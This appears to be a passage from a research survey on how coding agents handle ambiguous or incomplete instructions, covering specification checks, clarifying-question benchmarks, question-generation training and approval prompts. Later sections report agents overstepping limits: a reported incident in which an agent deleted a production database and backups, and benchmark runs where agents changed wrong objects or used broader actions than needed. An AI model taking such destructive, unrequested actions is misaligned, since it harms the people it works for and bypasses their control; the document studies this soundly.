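Lahiri uses the term intent formalization for translating what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. Tests and postconditions are weaker specifications, which a tool can check by running the program. Logical contracts are stronger, because a program verifier tries to prove them for every possible input. The strongest specifications are written in small languages for one kind of task and are complete enough for a tool to generate the code from them.

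Lahiri argues for moving along this range because people increasingly accept generated code without reading it, so review no longer catches misunderstandings. He adds that the models that write code can also draft specifications, and that verification software has matured over decades. The early evidence is promising. On a collection of real bugs in Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. A system called 3DGen turned the prose standards for 20 network formats into specifications, from which a compiler produced verified parsers. Much of this work comes from Lahiri's group, and he acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from benchmark problems.

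The main obstacle is checking the specification, since only the user can say whether it is right. Lahiri proposes using tests to measure a specification's soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it accepts the correct output of every test, and its completeness is the share of altered, wrong outputs it rejects.

Suppose the approved test maps [1, 2, 1] to [1, 2], and a postcondition requires each input value to appear exactly once in the result, with nothing else. The postcondition accepts [1, 2], so it is sound. It rejects the altered outputs [1], [2] and [1, 2, 2] but accepts [2, 1], for a completeness of 75%. Adding either "in order of first occurrence", which is the intended rule, or "in ascending order", which is not, raises completeness to 100%. A specification that passes these checks can therefore misstate the intent in the same way as a program that passes the test.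 An approved output for an input like [2, 1, 2] would show which rule is intended, because the two rules give different results.

The measures can still find mistakes that people overlook. Expert reviewers gave a strong rating to one specification for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required the result to contain only elements found in both arrays, with no duplicates, but didn't require it to contain all of them. An empty result therefore always satisfied the specification. Automated completeness checks exposed the gap.

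Lahiri lists six other obstacles. Real systems have side effects, shared state and several processes running at once, which make it hard even to define what a postcondition should mean. Models are weak at the logic of the richer specification languages, and verifiers have trouble evaluating it on concrete inputs. Users need readable explanations of formal conditions, and the specifications have to fit into code review and automated testing. Tools also need a way to decide which conditions are worth a user's time without much computation, because sampling many versions of a large program requires a lot of it. Most programming changes existing code, so the intent is spread over the new request, the old code and its tests, and a specification has to cover both what should change and what should stay the same.

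## Coding agents on whole repositories

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits a code base over many steps. Developers often give it an issue (a bug report or feature request), and it returns a patch, the set of edits meant to resolve the issue. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools and controls what text goes into the model's input.

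A repository issue can be as ambiguous as a request for one function. If it asks for duplicate customer records to be removed, the agent could drop every repeated record (reading A), keep the first copy (B) or keep the last (C). An existing test in the repository may show that the newest record has to survive, so the agent can choose C without asking the user. But an agent that chooses A and runs its clean-up on the live database will delete every copy of the repeated records before anyone has seen any output.

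Comparing candidate solutions also takes much more computation when the agent works on a whole repository. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded about 107,000 tokens per agent run with complete instructions in *AM-Bench*, and up to 181,000 with incomplete ones. Ten candidates would take more than a million tokens before the agent asked its first question, whereas SpecFix used about 6,800 to rewrite a function's requirement. Each candidate needs its own copy of the project, with the right libraries, services and data, or one run's changes will affect the next.

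### What the repository can answer

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, studied 100 recorded sessions between developers and agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have come from the project, and the agent had to get the rest from the user.

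Sometimes an agent can resolve an ambiguity only by inspecting the project. In one example, a checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so a plain retry would charge customers twice. Asking the user wouldn't reveal this, because the user doesn't know it.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the code, records or experiments. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them. The success rates of eight frontier models were between 53 (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 67 percentage points lower with these instructions than with the full specification. Most failures came from poor use of evidence. Agents fixed the reported case but missed the rule behind it, or never opened the record that would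 have resolved the ambiguity. The size of the drop depends on how much the instructions omit, so it is weak evidence about ordinary requests, but the results show that agents can miss an answer that is in the repository.

### Whether asking helps

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested clarifying questions on 500 real issues from 12 Python repositories, all of which human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. GPT-4o shortened each issue to a summary, mostly by removing code snippets and error messages. Each model then worked with the full issue, with the summary alone, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full issue and knew which files needed changes. When the simulated user was available, the prompt required the model to ask questions.

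Asking significantly raised the share of resolved issues for all six models, by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. When they could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The absolute scores of the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, are uncertain because the text puts both between 41% and 46%, but a breakdown by type of question implies about 62% and 55%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 also took more steps with a user than without one, averaging 75 instead of 65.

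Agents sometimes asked users for information they could have found by searching the code, such as file locations. DeepSeek-V2 resolved 13.19% of issues when it learned these locations from the user and 4.62% when it didn't. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when given the locations, apparently because it searched the repository anyway. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from 4.03 questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder did from 6.02.

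#### Asking by choice

In a second experiment, the models could choose whether to ask. The table shows how often they did so, in percent, when the prompt merely allowed questions and when it called them critical to success:

| Model | Full issue, allowed | Summary, allowed | Full issue, urged | Summary, urged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 56 | 3 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 19 | 36 | 90 |
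| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 34 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30 | 69 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 43 | 93 | 94 |

Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished the two kinds of text far better than the models in Orchid did. But a short summary without any code is easy to recognise as incomplete, so this result doesn't show that the model would notice a single missing tie-breaking rule. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also counted only questions in the first three turns.

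In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created subtler gaps by removing one or two details from tasks that agents could normally solve. They gave the agents an optional tool for asking a simulated user questions. Their 285 task variants include 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real code repairs. The scores below are pass@3, the percentage of tasks where at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Model | Complete task | Details missing | Missing, may ask | Runs with a question |
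|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0 | 79 | 79 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3 | 69 | 73 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7 | 73 | 72 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that asked often and gained much. Its 91% can exceed its score on complete tasks because the 100 variants come from 75 tasks, some of which count more than once. Gemini 3 Flash serves as an accidental control because it never asked. Its pass@3 changed by one point, so GPT-5.2's 22-point gain is unlikely to be noise. The average share of target tests passed is a less trustworthy measure, because it rose by 8.1 points for GPT-5.2 and by 7.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, which had received no answers.

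Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions much more often on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that use outside tools, than it did in code bases. It asked in 73% of MCP-Atlas runs and gained 32 points. How often a model asks therefore depends on the task as well as the model. It asked less in code bases possibly because it could look for the answer itself.

The prompt's description of the user's availability also affected how many questions the agent asked and how much its score improved. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 MCP-Atlas runs, and its average checkpoint score rose by 16.7 points. With the original prompt, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the prompt described a supervisor who was waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6, so most of the extra improvement came with the first 62 additional questions.

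#### Goals, context and limits

Huang and colleagues compared complete and incomplete versions of the same 48 tasks, adapted from command-line and office-style workflows. They made either the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) ambiguous or left it out. Five models in four harnesses ran every version three times, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and respected the original constraints. All figures are percentages:

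| Instruction | Completed | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Estimate with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

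Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This is optimistic because it assumes that one question recovers everything the instruction left out.

A missing constraint is more dangerous than an unclear goal because the agent can still produce work that looks complete, whereas an unclear goal usually stops it from finishing. The estimates imply that agents asked questions in roughly a third of runs when the goal was missing, but in only about one in 25 when a constraint was missing. The zero partly reflects the test's design, since the test applies rules that the request never mentioned, but real users may also forget to state such rules.

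It isn't settled whether vague wording is worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues found that phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a plain omission could prompt a question. In AM-Bench, omission lowered success more than ambiguity did in all three domains. The estimates suggest a way to partly reconcile these results, at least for goals. Agents asked more often when the goal was missing, and when the estimates assume those questions are answered, success is higher with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one.

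Results also depended on the harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one DeepSeek model's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete tasks but ranked fourth and fifth of five on incomplete ones. A model's score in one harness, or only on complete tasks, is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle incomplete tasks in another harness.

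### Which questions to ask

A user who has to answer six questions per issue may stop answering. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask all its questions in one message before a separate agent starts work. They measured how much each kind of missing information affects the result and which questions a user can answer, and based the training on both.

#### The value of missing information

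Reviewers' notes on 112 badly specified issues yielded six categories of information: errors, expected behaviour, implementation details, steps to reproduce the problem, software versions, and outside references. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 issues three times each, removing some of these categories. An agent built on the open model Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7% of the 700 rewrites it was tested on, compared with 43.8% of the full issues.

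They used Shapley values to divide credit among the categories. A category's Shapley value is the average change in the predicted chance of success when that category is added, taken over every order in which the categories could be added. Suppose the chance is 20% with neither error information nor implementation details, 35% with only error information, 25% with only implementation details, and 44% with both. Error information adds 15 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, so its value is 17. Implementation details add 5 or 9 points, so their value is 7. The two values sum to the full 24-point rise.

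The weights below are the average sizes of these contributions, scaled to add up to 1. The other columns show how GPT-5 and the finished CLARITI model distributed their questions.

| Missing information | Weight | GPT-5's questions (%) | CLARITI's questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.340 | 10.2 | 26.4 |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4 | 12.3 |
| Versions and environment | 0.163 | 19.5 | 16.1 |
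| Steps to reproduce | 0.143 | 30.2 | 19.6 |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Outside references | 0.065 | 2.2 | 5.5 |

An error message often names the file or line where the program failed, which may explain why it ranks first. But the confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as a trend rather than a firm ranking. The averages also ignore whether a contribution was positive or negative, so they measure influence rather than benefit. The weights are the same for every issue, whereas expected information gain depends on the candidates being considered.

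They argue that the information people omit most often isn't the information that matters most, but the paper reports the supporting figures inconsistently. In the text, 65% of the badly specified issues lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, while the table of categories swaps the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable and the most often omitted, and much of the mismatch disappears.

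#### Questions that users can answer

Next, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote questions about 500 shortened issues. GPT-5 also judged each question by comparing it with the full issue. It labelled a question answerable if only the full issue contained the answer, redundant if the shortened issue already had it, and unanswerable if neither did.

Answerable questions tended to be small requests, ask for a precise value or something the user could copy or observe, or name an action the user could take. For instance, a user can answer "Share the stack trace" by copying text, whereas "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the program's internals. The differences were statistically significant but small. The full issue is also an imperfect substitute for a real user, who might know more than they wrote or no longer have the error message.

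#### The reward

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 3,000 shortened issues paired with suitable questions. The model learned to ask questions, but they were often generic or about details already in the text. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,000 other issues.

The obvious reward would be whether the agent solves the issue after getting the answers. That would require a full agent run of up to 30 steps for every set of questions the model tried, and the result wouldn't reveal which question had helped. They therefore scored the questions themselves, in four stages:

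1. **Non-redundancy** is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
2. **Diversity** is the share that aren't generic or similar to other questions.
3. **Answerability** is the share that the full issue can answer.
4. **Relevance** is the average weight of the questions' categories.

The reward is the average of the four scores,

r = ¼ (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄),

but a set that misses the threshold at one stage gets zero there and skips the later stages. The order matters because a redundant question is easy to answer. If an issue says that the build fails with exit code 1, "What exit code does the build return?" would otherwise earn credit for answerability while adding nothing. (The weights in the table can't be exactly the ones in the reported relevance scores, which are about 0.6, because no average of them can exceed 0.340. The software presumably rescales them.)

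None of the four scores measures whether the questions cover everything that is missing, so one good question about an error can score as well as three that fill every gap. The reward has no explicit penalty for each question, but an extra redundant or unanswerable question lowers it. On one issue where GPT-5 nano wrote only redundant questions and GPT-5 only unanswerable ones, CLARITI asked nothing.

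#### Results

The final test used 250 shortened issues, with the same Seed OSS agent throughout and a simulated user who answered from the full text:

| Source of questions | Issues solved (%) | Answerable share | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 0.339 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 0.369 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 0.373 | 3.0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2 | 0.382 | 1.5 |
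| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4 | 0.341 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0 | 0.390 | 2.2 |
| Full issue | 41.6 | – | – |

CLARITI resolved 92 issues (36.80%) and GPT-5 resolved 89 (35.6%), so their results were nearly equal. CLARITI's main advantage was that it asked 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues emphasise that CLARITI reached 88% of the score achieved with the full issue, but an agent that receives no answers already reaches 54% of that score. Relative to that baseline, CLARITI recovered 75% of the score lost to missing information, and GPT-5 recovered 69%.

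Most of the questions still got no useful answer. On average, about 1.1 of CLARITI's three questions and 1.9 of GPT-5's five were answerable. More answers didn't lead to more solved issues, which fits the idea that the choice of question matters.

The results for the versions with a stage removed are harder to interpret. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. But the version without the answerability stage still did slightly better than asking nothing, and GPT-5 nano solved five points more with almost the same answerable share. With 250 issues, the standard error of each score is about three points. The answerability stage clearly helped in this training run, but why it helped remains unclear.

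CLARITI also asks its questions before the agent has explored the code, and it is weaker than GPT-5 at spotting gaps that only someone who understands the implementation would notice. A combined system could let the agent search the code first and pass its findings to the question generator.

### When to ask

An agent that explores before asking for missing information may build on a wrong assumption in the meantime. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of this delay without relying on agents to ask. In 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks, they inserted the missing information as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed with complete instructions.

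The table gives pass@3 in percent for the clearest cases:

| Tasks and missing detail | Never told | Told at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

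On the short tool tasks, information about the goal added 38 points when given at the start and almost nothing when given by the middle. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents found some of it themselves.

According to the abstract, any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but the code repair results contradict this. Even 90% of the way through a repair, information about the goal added 25 points, and information about constraints or inputs added 12. One likely reason is that an agent can revise a patch until it submits it, but can't take back a message sent through an outside tool. Late answers still meant more wasted work, since the agent took about ten unnecessary actions before an answer at 90%, compared with fewer than one before an answer at 10%.

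The code results come from only 18 variants, and two features of the design may make late answers look better than they are. Some of these tasks took a single action when the instructions were complete, so all five answer times fell at the same moment. A run with missing information may also last longer than one with complete instructions, in which case the 90% mark falls well before the run ends.

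In another 300 sessions on simulated office work, the agents decided when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. That is plausible for questions about goals, but the timing of answers about the goal had made no reliable difference on these office tasks. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible for an agent to read enough of the repository to avoid asking for information it contains, then clarify the goal before making its first edit.

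### Guessing what the user permits

A reviewer can still reject a bad patch, but an agent that deletes a branch, rolls back a release or clears a storage bucket may leave nothing to review. In the 2026 PocketOS incident, an agent was reportedly working on a test environment when it deleted the company's production database and its backups.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench to measure such mistakes in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Its 69 tasks are based on documented incidents, vulnerabilities and tool behaviour. Each task keeps the environment and the correct action fixed while varying the prompt in three ways: how clearly it states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the object (four levels), and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one (two levels). This gives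 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 prompts per task and 2,208 in all. Prompts to delete a branch, for example, range from naming a unique branch to asking for "the old one" when several branches fit.

Ji and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode in isolated containers with confirmation prompts turned off. A program compared each system before and after the run, and checked whether the agent had changed the intended object, touched a different one, or used a broader action than necessary. Depending on the agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. (The abstract gives this as a share of all runs, and the introduction as a share of the runs in which the agent acted.)

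Agents changed the wrong thing mainly because the prompt didn't make clear which object they should change. They were almost as willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would reach a shared or production system, although asking is most useful then. The headline rate shows that these agents often choose a target when they could ask which one the user means. It doesn't estimate how often they go wrong in normal use, because three quarters of the prompts deliberately leave the object at least partly unspecified.

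### Approvals and plans

Coding tools can require a person's approval before an agent acts on its guess about what the user wants. Ji and colleagues describe approval modes ranging from confirming every action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to full autonomy, and they see a trend towards autonomy. They cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which Anthropic gave as a reason for a more automatic mode.

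Most of those approvals may well have been correct. But an approval prompt is a weak clarifying question, because the user approves a command without checking whether the agent understood the request. If the user said "the old branch" and the prompt shows a long clean-up command, the user can easily miss that the agent chose the wrong branch. A prompt that named the agent's choice in full, such as "Delete the branch `release-2.3` from the production repository?", would work more like a distinguishing test, because a user who meant another branch could see the difference. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that harnesses support questions about specific unresolved details before any action that depends on them.

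In a plan mode, the agent presents its intended steps before it changes anything, so the user can reject a wrong reading when it is easiest to correct. Liu and colleagues found that a plan mode didn't make up for the requirements their agents had missed. Their users didn't know those requirements either, so they had no reason to object when a plan ignored them. A plan should help more when the user knows a requirement but didn't state it, though the experiment didn't test this case.

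### Comparing whole solutions

None of these benchmarks tests a system that samples several patches, finds where they behave differently and asks the user about it. LHAW comes closest, although Pu and colleagues use the comparison to build the benchmark and not to choose questions. They run an agent several times on each shortened task and record the final state of each run, meaning which of the task's checks it passed. They then sort the tasks as follows:

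- If no run succeeds, the missing detail is critical.
- If some runs succeed and the final states differ, the task is divergent.
- If every run reaches the same successful state, the detail was harmless.
- If every run fails in the same way and a model judges that the agent has solved a different but valid task, they discard the variant.

The discarded group is semantic collapse on a larger scale. If the request "find all users between 18 and 34" loses its age range, every run will return all users. Among 233 variants of the office tasks, 54 were divergent and 18 were in the discarded group. As with single functions, divergence doesn't prove ambiguity, since an agent's final states can also vary on a fully specified task.

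This comparison also depends on checks that an ordinary user doesn't have. For the code repairs, these are tests that fail before the correct fix and pass after it, and they exist only because somebody has already resolved the issue. A project's existing tests are a poor substitute, since patches based on different readings of the issue may all pass them.

In practice, instead of comparing programs, agents search the repository, ask questions based on the issue text, or show the user a plan or a command. These methods take less computation, but none checks whether different answers would lead to different code.

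A tool could compromise by comparing only the part of the patch that depends on the unclear requirement. For the customer records, it could let the agent find the function that merges duplicates, sample ten versions of that function, and run them on three invented records, the first and last from the same customer. The user would see which records each version keeps and choose one before anything touched the live database. This would reduce the computation to what a single function needs, but it wouldn't work for gaps that spread over many files or involve outside services. The ten versions could also all agree, leaving the user nothing to choose between.
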